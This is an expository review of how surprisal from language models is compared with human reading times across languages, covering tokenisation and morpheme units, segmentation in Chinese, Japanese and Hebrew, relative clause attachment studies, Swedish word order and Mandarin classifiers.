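Schwartz, Tyers and colleagues (2020) note in *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* that Turkish and Finnish are near the world average in how much meaning a word carries, although computational linguists often treat them as extreme. Polysynthetic languages such as Inuktitut are the extreme cases. In these languages, one word can express what takes a sentence in English, and a large share of words occur only once in a corpus.

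### What each unit hides

A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that has a meaning or a grammatical function, such as "house" or the plural "-s". The table gives the averages for the example in four units.

| Unit | evlerimizde | in our houses | What the average hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 12 bits | 4 bits | how much the language puts into one word |
| Morpheme | 3 bits | 3 bits | disputes over where to cut, and forms that can't be cut |
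| Letter | 1.09 bits | 1.09 bits | how much of the sound and meaning the script writes down |
| Phrase | 12 bits | 12 bits | which part of the phrase was surprising |

A fifth option is to use the whole sentence as the unit. This avoids having to define a word, but it doesn't show where in the sentence the difficulty arose, which is usually what researchers want to know from a reading study.

The number of morphemes per word also varies within a language. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), which presents a set of Turkish language tests, reports that words in its texts have an average of 2.25 morphemes, with a median of 2 and a 99th percentile of 8.

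Morphemes look like the fairer unit in this example, but some languages don't build words by adding pieces end to end. Arabic "kataba" ("he wrote") and "kātib" ("writer") share the consonants k-t-b but differ in the vowels between them, so you can't separate the root from the rest by cutting the word into consecutive pieces.

Letters are easy to count, but their number depends on the script, so the equal averages in the Turkish example are partly luck. Hebrew "vehabayit" ("and the house") has five letters in Hebrew spelling, which leaves out most vowels, while the English phrase has 11. If both carried 11 bits, the averages would be 2.2 bits per letter in Hebrew and 1 in English.

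The unit also affects the controls in a regression. Most studies control for spillover by including the previous word's surprisal, but that word may be a short preposition in one language and a noun with four endings in another. In the data of Wilcox and colleagues, gaze duration rose roughly linearly with the previous word's surprisal in English, Italian, Korean, Russian, Greek and Spanish. In Finnish, German and Hebrew, the relation was negative or hard to interpret. Word size can't fully explain this difference, because Korean also adds many endings to its words but shows the roughly linear rise.

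### How tokenisers cut words with many endings

The most common kind of tokeniser, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large text until its vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequency alone therefore determines where a word is split.

In an agglutinative language, this procedure splits more words. A Turkish verb can have thousands of forms, so most forms are rare even when the verb is common. The cuts may also miss morpheme boundaries. A tokeniser might divide "evlerimizde" into "evleri" and "mizde", cutting through "-imiz" ("our"), because "evleri" ("their house") is a common word.

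Even if the tokenizer cuts a word in the wrong place, adding up the tokens' surprisals still gives the word's surprisal in principle. But the researcher can't get the surprisal of "-imiz" alone. The model's estimates may also be worse if it learns less about an ending that appears in many different fragments.

Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, measured how often a tokeniser's cuts match morpheme boundaries. For example, "books" divides correctly into "book" and "s". A tokeniser that produces "boo", "k" and "s" makes two cuts and only one is correct, so its precision is 1/2. It finds the only real boundary, so its recall is 1. Recall alone would be a poor measure, because a tokeniser that cut every word into single letters would score perfectly.

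Precision was low for all five tokenisers tested, from 0.11 for BLOOM's to 0.23 for XGLM's. Recall was between 0.33 and 0.56. Llama 2's tokeniser had the highest recall, probably because it cuts words into so many pieces. For some languages in non-Latin scripts, the Llama tokenisers produce pieces smaller than a character.

These scores may be too low for Turkish. The method finds the stem by comparing a word with its dictionary form and treats everything after the stem as a single suffix. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026), a study of tokenisation in Irish, reports the criticism that this misses the boundaries between suffixes, which are common in Turkish. In "evlerimizde", the method counts only the boundary after "ev", so a tokeniser that correctly split the word into its four morphemes would have a precision of 1/3. The method also leaves out irregular forms, all Semitic languages and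 most languages with few affixes, including Chinese and Vietnamese, because too few of their words divide into a stem and an affix.

Poor alignment is not a good enough reason to reject a model. Arnett and colleagues also compared the alignment scores with the models' performance on seven language tasks. Alignment explained at most 2.4 per cent of the variation in performance, and models with better-aligned tokenisers tended to perform slightly worse. However, none of the tasks involved reading times.

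### Morphemes and tokens as predictors of reading time

Nair and Resnik (2023), in *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes*, tested whether surprisal predicts reading times better when a model works with morphemes. They trained three 5-gram models on the same American English text, split into whole words for one model, GPT-2's tokens for another, and morphemes identified by an automatic analyser for the third. For each model, they added up the surprisals within each word to predict that word's reading time, so the results are directly comparable.

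Whether the text was divided into words, tokens or morphemes made no significant difference overall. On the Dundee newspaper corpus, surprisal improved the log-likelihood by about 0.01 per word with every model. On Natural Stories, the gains were 0.009 for words, 0.010 for tokens and 0.008 for morphemes.

This comparison was unlikely to show a large difference between tokens and words, because GPT-2's tokeniser split only about 5 per cent of the words in these corpora. The morphological analyser split about a quarter. When Nair and Resnik analysed split and unsplit words separately, the token model predicted reading times significantly worse for split words than for unsplit ones, but the morpheme model did not.

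One sentence in Natural Stories shows how splitting a word can affect the surprisal of a later word. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "tulips" into "tul" and "ips" but keeps "bulbs" whole, while the analyser splits them into "tulip" and "s", and "bulb" and "s". "Bulb" is easy to predict soon after "tulip" but hard to predict from a fragment such as "ips", and the token model gave "bulbs" a much higher surprisal than the morpheme model did. A reader who has just seen "tulips" would presumably not find "bulbs" surprising.

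A 5-gram model is especially prone to this problem because it uses at most four preceding units as context. A neural model can combine "tul" and "ips" and use the result in later predictions. The short window also disadvantages the morpheme model, since four morphemes usually cover less text than four words.

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *The Impact of Token Granularity*, tested neural models of three sizes with vocabularies from 256 to 128,000 tokens. Smaller vocabularies split words into smaller pieces. Averaged across the three sizes, surprisal from the trained models predicted English reading times best with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000. The differences between vocabularies were much smaller for the largest models, which had evidently learned to make similar predictions from different pieces.

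They also measured surprisal before any training, when a model gives every token nearly the same probability. For a word of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, this gives

$$s(w) \approx n \log_2 V$$

If a model gives equal probability to all 256 tokens in its vocabulary, each token has a surprisal of 8 bits. A word's surprisal then depends only on its number of tokens, so "journey" has 56 bits if the tokeniser cuts it into seven pieces, and "to" has 8 bits if it stays whole. Although the model has no information about English, these values improved predictions of reading times beyond word length and frequency. The total gain over ten reading measures was about 2,220 with a vocabulary of 256 tokens, 2,550 with 4,000 and 1,900 with 128,000. When the pieces are very small, surprisal mostly repeats word length, which the regression already includes. Most words have the same surprisal when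 the pieces are very large, because they are single tokens.

Part of a model's apparent success can therefore come from its tokeniser. The risk is greater when comparing languages, because the same multilingual tokeniser may leave most English words whole but split most Turkish ones.

All of this evidence on morphemes and token size comes from English, where the choice of unit matters least. Tsipidi and colleagues included Turkish, Hebrew, Greek and Russian, but they summed surprisal over each space-separated word and did not compare tokens with morphemes. Reading data suitable for that comparison exist. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), a survey of datasets, lists the Turkish part of MECO and TURead, in which 196 people read 192 short Turkish texts. It also lists two datasets on word structure in Uighur, another agglutinative language.

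### Aligning tokens and words in Chinese

In a language written with spaces, each of a model's tokens nearly always falls within a single word. Chinese is written without spaces, so the people who prepare a reading corpus divide the text into words by their own rules, which differ from those of the model's tokeniser.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, the Chinese study by Zhu, Xu and colleagues, distinguishes four cases, all of which occur in one sentence about company leaders:

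- The two divisions match: both treat 国内 ("domestic") as one unit.
- The model's division is finer: the corpus has 老总 ("leader") as one word, but the model has two tokens, 老 and 总.
- The corpus's division is finer: the corpus separates 企业 ("company") from the particle 的, and the model joins them.
- The boundaries cross: the corpus divides 这些人才 ("these talents") into 这些 ("these") and 人才 ("talents"), while the model divides it into 这些人 ("these people") and 才.

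To align the corpus's division of the text with the model's, Zhu and colleagues looked for the shortest spans of text whose ends are boundaries in both. In 这些人才, the corpus has boundaries after the second and fourth characters, and the model has them after the third and fourth. They share only the boundary after the fourth, so all four characters form one span. The span's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

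The table gives the share of spans in each case for the three corpora.

| | GECO-CN (novel) | HKP (news) | MECO (encyclopedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions match | 50.4% | 79.7% | 62.9% |
| Model's division is finer | 27.9% | 6.2% | 27.1% |
| Corpus's division is finer | 15.0% | 13.3% | 6.6% |
| Boundaries cross | 6.7% | 0.8% | 3.4% |

The tokeniser was the same for all three corpora, so the differences come from the texts and from each corpus's rules for what counts as a word. "Per word" may therefore mean different things even within one language.

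There also isn't always a single correct division. Kiegeland and colleagues give the example 乒乓球拍卖完了. If 拍卖 is a word, the sentence means that the ping-pong ball auction is over. If 球拍 belongs together, it means that the ping-pong paddles have sold out. A corpus can record only one of these divisions, but someone reading from left to right may not have settled on either.

### Which reading times can be added

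When a span contains several corpus words, the researcher needs one reading time for all of them. For total time, this is the sum of the words' total times, because the measure counts every fixation.

The first fixation duration for a span is that of whichever word in it the reader looked at first, not the sum across its words. GECO-CN and HKP contain enough information to identify that word. MECO doesn't, so Zhu and colleagues excluded MECO's multi-word spans from the analysis of first fixations.

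The gaze duration of a span can't be calculated from the gaze durations of its individual words, because it ends when the eyes first leave the span. Suppose one reader looks at word A for 200 milliseconds, moves straight to word B for 180, and then reads on. Another looks at A for 200 milliseconds, goes back to an earlier part of the sentence, and then looks at B for 180. The gaze durations for A and B are the same for both readers, but the gaze duration for the two-word span is 380 milliseconds for the first reader and 200 for the second.

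| | Reader who goes straight on | Reader who goes back first |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration on A | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Gaze duration on B | 180 ms | 180 ms |
| Gaze duration on the span | 380 ms | 200 ms |
| Total time on the span | 380 ms | 380 ms |

Both readers have the same gaze durations for the separate words. They differ in whether their gaze left the span after the first word and before the second, which the corpora don't record.

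Zhu and colleagues therefore dropped the gaze durations of all multi-word spans, which make up 21.7 per cent of the spans in GECO-CN, 14.1 per cent in HKP and 10.0 per cent in MECO. The loss isn't random, because a tokeniser joins neighbouring words that often occur together. Many of the missing spans are probably common, predictable combinations like 企业的. The remaining gaze durations thus come from a different selection of text than the total times. This adds some uncertainty to any contrast between the two measures, including the finding that larger models lose more predictive power for some measures than for others.

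Researchers can avoid dropping data in two ways. If they have the record of individual fixations, they can assign each fixation to a character and calculate gaze duration for any span, as Kiegeland and colleagues did for the English part of MECO. They can also convert the model's token probabilities into character probabilities, as Giulianelli and colleagues recommend. They can then keep the corpus's own words without merging spans.

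### Phrases in Japanese and joined words in Hebrew

Japanese is also written without spaces. Its main eye-tracking corpus, BCCWJ-EyeTrack, records gaze durations for bunsetsu, phrases made up of a content word and the particles or endings that follow it. The sentence "inu ga sakana o taberu" ("the dog eats fish") has three: "inu ga" (the dog, marked as subject), "sakana o" (fish, marked as object) and "taberu" (eats).

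In Kuribayashi and colleagues' study of context length, Japanese phrases averaged 3.4 tokens and English words 1.3. Japanese sentences averaged 7.9 phrases and English ones 17.8 words. The study limited context by counting these units, so a limit of one preceding unit gave the Japanese models over twice as many tokens as the English ones. Short contexts improved predictions more clearly in Japanese, but they were not equally short in the two languages.

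Tokens also must not cross phrase boundaries. A token that crosses one belongs partly to each phrase, and its surprisal can't be divided between them without a character model. Kuribayashi and colleagues rejected existing Japanese GPT-2 models because their tokenisers missed 16.4 per cent of the boundaries in the reading corpus. They trained their own models instead, first dividing the text into morphemes with an automatic analyser and then applying the tokeniser within each morpheme. Since the phrases consist of whole morphemes, no token could cross a phrase boundary.

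Hebrew has spaces, but it writes several short function words as part of the word that follows. In "vehabayit", "ve" is "and", "ha" is "the" and "bayit" is "house". The whole word could have high surprisal because "and" was unexpected or because "house" was. In English, these effects would be on separate words, and readers would often skip "the". Comparing gaze duration on "vehabayit" with gaze duration on "house" would therefore mix the effects of the function words with those of the noun.

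Adding up the total times for "and", "the" and "house" in English is better than dividing the Hebrew word. "In a house" and "in the house" are spelled the same in Hebrew because the article merges with the preposition, so only context shows whether an article is there. Readers may also fixate such a short word only once, and there is no sensible way to divide one fixation between "and" and "house". Kiegeland and colleagues found the same limit in English, where surprisal significantly improved predictions of gaze duration and total time when the units were words. It did not improve predictions of any measure when the units were single characters, since readers rarely fixate characters individually.

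### A procedure for choosing the unit

The unit should match the human data. In self-paced reading, the unit is the text that appeared at each button press. In eye tracking, it is the region for which the corpus reports reading times, unless individual fixations are available. Researchers can usually merge regions afterwards but can't split them.

The researcher then compares the model's token boundaries with the region boundaries. If no token crosses a region boundary, each region's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, corrected for word endings if the tokens include the preceding space. If tokens do cross boundaries, the researcher can convert token probabilities to character probabilities, use a model trained on text that was divided before tokenization, or merge the regions that share a token. The study should report how many regions each step merged or removed in each language.

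The baseline regression should include the region's length in characters, its frequency and its number of tokens. The frequency must be for the whole unit, which a list of word frequencies doesn't provide for a merged span or a Japanese phrase. Kiegeland and colleagues estimate frequency for any unit by generating text with the language model and averaging the unit's probability over that text. Including the number of tokens controls for the effect that Oh and Schuler found in untrained models. Because tokenisers split rare words, this control may also absorb part of a genuine surprisal effect, so results are worth reporting with and without it.

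Researchers should also repeat the analysis with a second unit. A comparison of Turkish and English, for example, could first use written words, then merge English function words with their nouns so that "in our houses" is one region, like "evlerimizde". Predictive power is not comparable between the two analyses, as Kiegeland and colleagues warn, because changing the unit changes the number of observations and the controls.

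The number of milliseconds per bit is easier to compare. Suppose each word takes $a$ milliseconds plus $k$ milliseconds per bit. The total time for a span of $n$ words is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(a + k\,s_i\right) = n\,a + k \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

The rate $k$ is the same for words and spans if the regression includes the number of words. In real data, $k$ may be higher in the merged analysis because a larger region captures spillover that would otherwise fall on the next word. If an apparent difference between Turkish and English disappears when the English words are merged, it probably came from how the two languages write their words.

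## Comparing languages that put the deciding word in different places

Even when a study uses sensible units, the languages it compares may resolve the same ambiguity at different points in the sentence. Relative clause attachment is the best-studied case. "The relative of the actor who drank" can mean that the relative drank (high attachment, to the head noun) or that the actor did (low attachment, to the noun embedded under it). Many languages have this ambiguity, but some put the relative clause after the two nouns and others before.

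| Language | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | the relative | of the actor | who drank |
| Spanish | el pariente | del actor | que bebía |
| Turkish | içki içen (drinking alcohol) | oyuncunun (actor's) | akrabası (relative) |
| Japanese | nonda (drank) | haiyū no (actor's) | shinseki (relative) |
| Korean | sul-eul masin (drank alcohol) | baeu-ui (actor's) | chincheok (relative) |
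| Chinese | hē jiǔ de (drink alcohol + particle) | yǎnyuán de (actor's) | qīnqi (relative) |

In English and Spanish, the reader knows both nouns before the clause begins. In the other four languages, the clause comes first, so the reader learns that somebody drank before learning who. The noun next to the clause is the low one in all six languages, but it is the second noun in English and the first in Turkish.

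### What the reader knows at each word

All six phrases stay ambiguous to the end. To measure an attachment effect with surprisal, a researcher needs a version in which some word rules out one reading. In English and Spanish, a verb that agrees in number can do this if one noun is singular and the other plural.

| English | Spanish | What the reader knows |
|---|---|---|
| with the nephew | con el sobrino | there is one noun a clause could describe |
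| of the teachers | de los maestros | there are two |
| that | que | a relative clause has begun, and either noun is possible |
| was | estaba | the verb is singular, so the clause describes the nephew |
| divorced | divorciado | nothing new about attachment |

A Turkish sentence about a servant and an actress gives the reader the same kinds of information in a different order.

| Turkish | Literal meaning | What the reader knows |
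|---|---|---|
| balkonda duran | standing on the balcony | somebody is on the balcony |
| aktrisin | actress's | it may be the actress, but the ending shows that another noun will follow |
| hizmetçisini | servant | it may be either of them |
| vurdu | (someone) shot | it may still be either of them |

The Turkish form "duran" is the same for one person or several, so number can't show which noun the clause modifies. Verbs in Japanese, Korean and Chinese don't agree in number with their subjects either, so researchers working on these languages usually have to rely on meaning. In "okula kaydedilen müdürün yeğeni" ("the nephew of the principal who was enrolled in the school"), the clause comes first and the principal second. Schools don't enrol their principals, so at "müdürün" ("principal's") the reader has evidence for high attachment before seeing the word for "nephew".

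The deciding word is now a noun, and its surprisal depends on much more than attachment. A version with low attachment needs a different noun in the same place, such as "öğrencinin" ("student's"). "Student's" is far more likely than "principal's" to follow "enrolled in the school", so a model could give it a much lower surprisal without any preference for low attachment.

One remedy is to keep the noun and change the clause. Suppose "müdürün" has a surprisal of 14 bits after "enrolled in the school" and 11 after "standing on the balcony", while "öğrencinin" has 6 and 9. After the enrolling clause, the two nouns differ by 8 bits. Compared with the balcony clause, the enrolling clause raises the surprisal of "müdürün" by 3 bits and lowers that of "öğrencinin" by 3. Comparing each noun with itself cancels out its frequency but not its association with enrolling, so a difference of 3 bits here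 doesn't measure the same thing as a difference of 3 bits at "was" in English.

### English and Spanish

Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment*, tested whether models prefer the same attachment as readers. They used 24 sentences from a 2003 study by Eva Fernández, who had found that English speakers preferred low attachment and Spanish speakers high attachment. The Spanish sentences are translations of the English ones. Each comes in two versions, which differ only in the number of the nouns:

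- High: "Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew of the teachers that was divorced."
- Low: "Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephews of the teacher that was divorced."

The measure is the surprisal of "was" in the high version minus its surprisal in the low version:

$$D = s_{\text{high}}(\text{was}) - s_{\text{low}}(\text{was})$$

A positive value means the model expected low attachment. The measured word is the same in both versions. Half the sentences use "were" instead of "was", which reverses the order of the singular and plural nouns and so controls for any general effect of that order.

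Davis and van Schijndel trained five LSTMs per language on Wikipedia text. They tested the models on the original sentences and on a larger set made by putting combinations of 40 common nouns into more sentence frames, for a total of 249,600 test sentences. On the larger set, $D$ averaged 0.77 in English and 0.21 in Spanish. On the original Spanish sentences, $D$ didn't differ reliably from zero. Only the English models therefore resembled readers of their language. The paper's title overstates the Spanish result, though, since the Spanish models showed no clear preference on the sentences that Spanish speakers had read.

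One can translate these differences into probabilities. Suppose a model expects high attachment with probability $h$, never makes an agreement error, and has a probability $k$ of starting the clause with the right form of "be". Then "was" has probability $hk$ in the high version and $(1-h)k$ in the low version, so

$$D = \log_2 \frac{1-h}{h}, \qquad h = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{D}}$$

The paper's formula gives no base for the logarithm, so the values could be in bits or nats. If they are in bits, the English models gave high attachment a probability of about 37 per cent and the Spanish models about 46 per cent. If they are in nats, the figures are 32 and 45 per cent. Either way, the Spanish models gave high and low attachment nearly equal probabilities.

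This calculation assumes perfect agreement, but another experiment shows that the models fell well short of it. In "Everybody ignored the boy that the girls hated that was boring", the last clause can only describe the boy. A model that correctly applied this constraint would assign "was" much lower surprisal here than after "the boys that the girl hated", where it is ungrammatical. The English models instead assigned lower surprisal to the ungrammatical version, by an average of 1.15. They were apparently matching the verb to the nearest noun, which is agreement attraction rather than attachment. Agreement attraction may also account for some of the 0.77.

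LSTMs can learn to prefer high attachment. Davis and van Schijndel also trained models on 120,000 sentences of an artificial language. When no relative clauses attached low, 20 that attached high were enough to make the models prefer high attachment. When a tenth of the sentences had relative clauses, some attaching high and some low, the models preferred high attachment if at least half of those clauses attached high, and low attachment if 40 per cent or fewer did.

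Real Spanish text falls near that boundary. Among clauses with only one possible attachment, low attachment was 69 per cent more frequent than high in the Spanish Wikipedia text and 21 per cent more frequent in a newspaper corpus, so high attachment made up about 37 and 45 per cent of these clauses respectively. The models' weak preference for low attachment is roughly what one would expect from such text.

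The mismatch with Spanish speakers is harder to explain. Davis and van Schijndel suggest that people rely on different considerations in writing than in interpreting, so text alone may never teach a model to interpret as people do. Two corpora are limited evidence for this conclusion, because encyclopedia and newspaper text are only a small part of what Spanish speakers read and hear. But if the proportions are the same in the rest, Spanish readers' preference can't come simply from how often each attachment occurs.

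### Italian, and newer models in English

Italian speakers reportedly prefer high attachment, as Spanish speakers do. Kamerath and De Santo (2025), in *Investigating Syntactic Biases in Multilingual Transformers with RC Attachment Ambiguities*, tested five transformers on 24 sets of Italian sentences. They kept the nouns constant and changed the verb:

- High: "Maria sentì la nonna delle ragazze che gridava gli insulti" (Maria heard the grandmother of the girls who was screaming the insults).
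- Low: the same sentence with "gridavano" ("were screaming").

Here the measured word differs between conditions. Suppose a model has no attachment preference but gives "gridava" 9 bits of surprisal and "gridavano" 11, because the plural form is rarer. The model then appears to prefer high attachment, because the high version has the lower surprisal. Adding sentences with the nouns' number reversed ("le nonne della ragazza") removes the problem. In those sentences the plural verb signals high attachment, so the 2-bit difference favors low attachment and the average difference is zero.

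None of the five models showed a significant attachment effect in Italian, but this is only weak evidence that they have no preference. The standard errors of the effect ranged from about 0.5 to 3.1, too large to detect a difference as small as the 0.21 in Spanish. The scores also look hard to compare across models. In the baseline condition, the average surprisal of the verb was about 2.5 for GePpeTto, an Italian GPT-2, and 46 for XLM-RoBERTa. GePpeTto is a left-to-right model, while the other four are masked models.

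In English, Kamerath and De Santo tested only the three multilingual models. XLM-RoBERTa preferred high attachment in both experiments, unlike English readers. Multilingual BERT preferred low attachment, but the preference was significant in only one experiment, and the remaining model showed no significant preference. Because all three models are masked, these results provide little evidence about left-to-right transformers.

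Pan and Kehler (2025) provide better evidence on that point in *Investigating the use of pragmatic inferences and the predictive power of language models in sentence processing*. They compared the probabilities of "is" and "are" after openings such as "Melissa babysits the children of the musician who". The four Llama 3.2 models they tested, each with about 1 or 3 billion parameters, strongly preferred low attachment, while GPT-2 showed no strong preference.

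They then replaced "babysits" with "detests". Readers expect to learn why Melissa detests the children, and a relative clause about the children can give the reason. In an earlier experiment with people, this kind of verb raised the share of high attachments from 36.5 to 50.6 per cent, which is equivalent to a shift of about 0.58 nats. All four Llama models shifted towards high attachment by a roughly similar amount, 0.38 to 0.74 nats, although the models still preferred low attachment overall. GPT-2 showed no reliable shift.

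Comparing "detests" with "babysits" also provides a better control than a single preference score. A model's general bias toward "is" over "are" affects both sentences equally, so subtracting one preference from the other removes it.

### Asking for an interpretation

Another approach is to show a model a sentence with an ambiguous relative clause and ask whom the clause describes. Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models*, did this with five chat models from 2023 and 2024. Each model read 128 sentences in each of six languages. For each sentence, it had to identify the relative clause and then name the person the clause modified. The table gives the percentage of high-attachment answers.

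| Model | English | Spanish | French | German | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 48 | 54 | 65 | 55 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23 | 88 | 81 | 93 | 52 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 33 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 22 | 27 | 27 | 70 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 39 | 44 | 46 | 60 | 0 |

All five models chose low attachment in English, but in Spanish their share of high-attachment answers ranged from 22 to 88 per cent. Japanese and Korean put the clause and nouns in the same order, yet most models answered differently in the two languages. Lee and colleagues excluded 58 per cent of the Japanese answers and 54 per cent of the Korean ones, mostly because the model had failed to identify the clause. Fewer than 300 answers remained in each language across all five models. The Korean result could therefore reflect which sentences the models parsed correctly.

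Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used 40 Turkish sentences in which both attachments were possible but one was more plausible. In "gazetecilerden kaçan mankenin koruması" ("the bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters"), the fashion model is more likely to have run away than the bodyguard. Eighty-six native speakers read the sentences and answered a "who" question. They chose high attachment 65.2 per cent of the time when it was the more plausible reading and 26.3 per cent when it wasn't, a difference of 38.9 percentage points. Karakaş scored the language models by a different method.

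For the language models, Karakaş wrote two short continuations of each sentence, one for each reading, and compared their average log probability per token. A continuation $y$ with $k$ tokens, after a sentence $x$, has the score

$$\frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{k}$$

The model's choice was the continuation with the higher score. A Turkish GPT-2 chose high attachment for 30 per cent of the sentences in both conditions. A Turkish version of a small DeepSeek model shifted by 10 points in the right direction, and Qwen3, tested on only half the sentences, shifted by 20 points in the wrong direction. No shift was statistically significant. With 20 sentences per condition, the test could just have detected a shift as large as the human one, but it can't distinguish a 10-point shift from zero. Averaging over tokens may also add noise, because it favours words that the tokeniser splits.

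### Why an answer is different evidence

The surprisal of "was" depends only on the probability the model assigned it from the preceding words. The model's answer to a question about the sentence can depend on the whole sentence, including how likely actors are to drink, and on how the researcher words the question. In the six-language study, the answer also depended on whether the model could interpret the term "relative clause", a skill unrelated to attachment.

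Answers also exaggerate small preferences. If a model gives "the actor" a probability of 55 per cent and always outputs its most probable answer, it will name the actor every time, even though the surprisal difference is only about 0.3 bits. Two models with almost the same probabilities can therefore give opposite answers to every question.

People's answers and reading times can disagree in the same way. Surprisal theory predicts how long a Spanish reader will spend on "estaba", but not which noun the reader will choose when asked afterwards. It is therefore best to compare a model's surprisals with reading times for the same sentences, and its answers with people's answers. *Do LLMs Disambiguate Italian Relative Clause Attachment?*, Kamerath and De Santo's two-page account of their experiment, mentions the choice between prompting and surprisal as one reason why studies of different languages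 may disagree.

Researchers often disagree about the human preferences. Lee and colleagues reproduce a list of languages sorted by attachment preference in which Bulgarian, German and Portuguese appear under both high and low attachment. The list gives Spanish as a high-attachment language, but in the human data they used for comparison, Spanish speakers preferred low attachment overall. Longer clauses increased high attachment in those data, and so did placing the two nouns in object position, with especially large effects in German and Spanish.

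In Italian, the attachment preference depends on the main verb. After a verb of perception, "la nonna che gridava" can describe an event, roughly "the grandmother screaming", as well as a person, "the grandmother who was screaming". The event reading, called a pseudo-relative, looks like a relative clause with high attachment, so it can inflate the apparent preference for high attachment. When the main verb rules out a pseudo-relative, as "worked with" does, Italian speakers prefer low attachment, as English speakers do.

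The evidence on Turkish is also mixed. Karakaş cites one study that found a preference for the nearer noun in some materials and another that found no stable preference once the meanings of the nouns were balanced. Anyone claiming that a model "fails to attach like a Turkish speaker" would need to specify which sentences the speakers read.

### Case in Swedish

Morphology can change where the deciding word falls even when two sentences have the same structure and length. Swedish pronouns, like English ones, have different forms for subject and object, but Swedish nouns don't. Swedish also allows the object to come first, so "Jag sparkar bollen" and "Bollen sparkar jag" both mean "I kick the ball".

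| Order | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject first | jag (I): must be the subject | sparkar (kick) | bollen (the ball) |
| Object first | bollen (the ball): subject or object | sparkar (kick) | jag (I): must be the subject, so the ball is the object |

Hörberg and Jaeger (2021), in *A Rational Model of Incremental Argument Interpretation*, estimated the probability of each order at every point in a sentence, using 16,552 sentences of written Swedish, about 5 per cent of which had the object first. In one sentence that begins with "de levande" ("the living"), the estimated probability of object-first order is 2 per cent after the noun phrase, 2 per cent after the verb and 99 per cent at "jag".

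Another sentence begins with "en liknande strävan" ("a similar striving"), followed by the verb for "discerns" and then "han" ("he"). The probability of object-first order rises from 38 per cent after the noun phrase to 99 per cent after the verb, because a striving doesn't usually discern things. The pronoun's case settles the order in both sentences, but in the second one most of the change in belief happens before the pronoun, so a region that starts at the pronoun would miss it.

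Hörberg and Jaeger tested this account in a self-paced reading experiment with 45 people. They predicted reading times from Bayesian surprise, the relative entropy between the probabilities of the two interpretations before and after each part of the sentence. Reading times increased with Bayesian surprise at the first noun phrase, the verb and the second noun phrase. Word surprisal did not account for the effect, since it also includes how predictable the particular word is.

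The two word orders are hard to compare directly because the third word is a noun in one and a pronoun in the other. A cleaner comparison keeps the order and changes the first noun. "Killen sparkar jag" ("the guy I kick") and "Bollen sparkar jag" ("the ball I kick") end with the same word, but only the guy could plausibly have done the kicking. Readers were slower at "jag" after "killen" than after "bollen". When the verb was "forget", they were instead slower after "bollen", and the difference appeared one word earlier, at the verb, presumably because a ball can't forget.

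### Classifiers in Mandarin

Mandarin puts a classifier between a word such as "that" and the noun. Many classifiers go only with certain nouns, such as 间 (jiān) for buildings and rooms, while 个 (gè) goes with most. A classifier that doesn't fit the next noun can therefore signal that a relative clause has begun. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models*, built test suites around this cue, with about 30 items in each.

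One of their sentences means "He left the factory that the friend started".

| Mandarin | Meaning | With 个 (general) | With 间 (buildings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 他离开了 | he left | an object will follow | an object will follow |
| 那个 / 那间 | that + classifier | most nouns could follow | a building should follow |
| 朋友 | friend | he left that friend | the friend isn't a building, so a clause has probably begun |
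| 开 | started | the friend isn't the object after all | the clause continues |
| 的工厂 | particle + factory | he left the factory | he left the factory |

The deciding word is the verb 开, and it should be more surprising after the general classifier. If the same phrase is the subject of the sentence, the deciding word is instead 的, the particle that closes the relative clause. "That friend started" can begin a main clause, so 开 rules nothing out. Wang and colleagues therefore measured surprisal at 开 in one suite and at 的 in the other. A study that always measured the fourth word of the phrase, or always the verb, would have measured the wrong word in one of the suites.

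Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of model on small Chinese corpora. When the phrase was the object, the neural models on average gave the verb a higher surprisal after the general classifier, as predicted, and the difference grew with more training text. When the phrase was the subject, only a recurrent neural network grammar trained on the larger corpus showed a significant effect. They suggest that models may predict a relative clause at the start of a sentence regardless of the classifier.

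The informative classifier may not make the sentence easier overall. 朋友 ("friend") should be very surprising after a classifier for buildings, so some of the difficulty may have moved there from 开. Measuring difficulty at both words would show how much. In self-paced reading, it would also help separate the effect at the verb from spillover from the noun.

### Word forms that look alike

Agreement attraction, as in "the key to the cabinets are rusty", offers a different way to look at morphology. One explanation is that readers who reach "are" search their memory for a plural subject, and "cabinets" partly matches. If so, a noun should interfere more when its form could also be that of a subject, an overlap linguists call syncretism.

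In the German phrase "die Stellungnahme gegen die Demonstrationen" ("the position against the demonstrations"), "die Demonstrationen" has the same form it would have as a subject. If "zu" ("on") replaces "gegen" ("against"), the article becomes "den", which can't introduce a subject. Earlier experiments found more agreement errors with "die" than with "den".

In *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, Turk and Neu (2026) tested similar contrasts in four languages, using a GPT-2-type model for each. They measured how much the verb's surprisal changed in ungrammatical sentences with a plural verb when the interfering noun was changed from singular to plural. A more negative change means more interference.

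| Language | Ambiguous form | Distinct form | Effect of ambiguity in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.01 | −0.54 | more errors |
| German | −0.60 | −0.66 | more errors |
| Russian | −0.54 | −0.04 | more errors, with one reversal |
| Turkish | −0.59 | −0.69 | none found |

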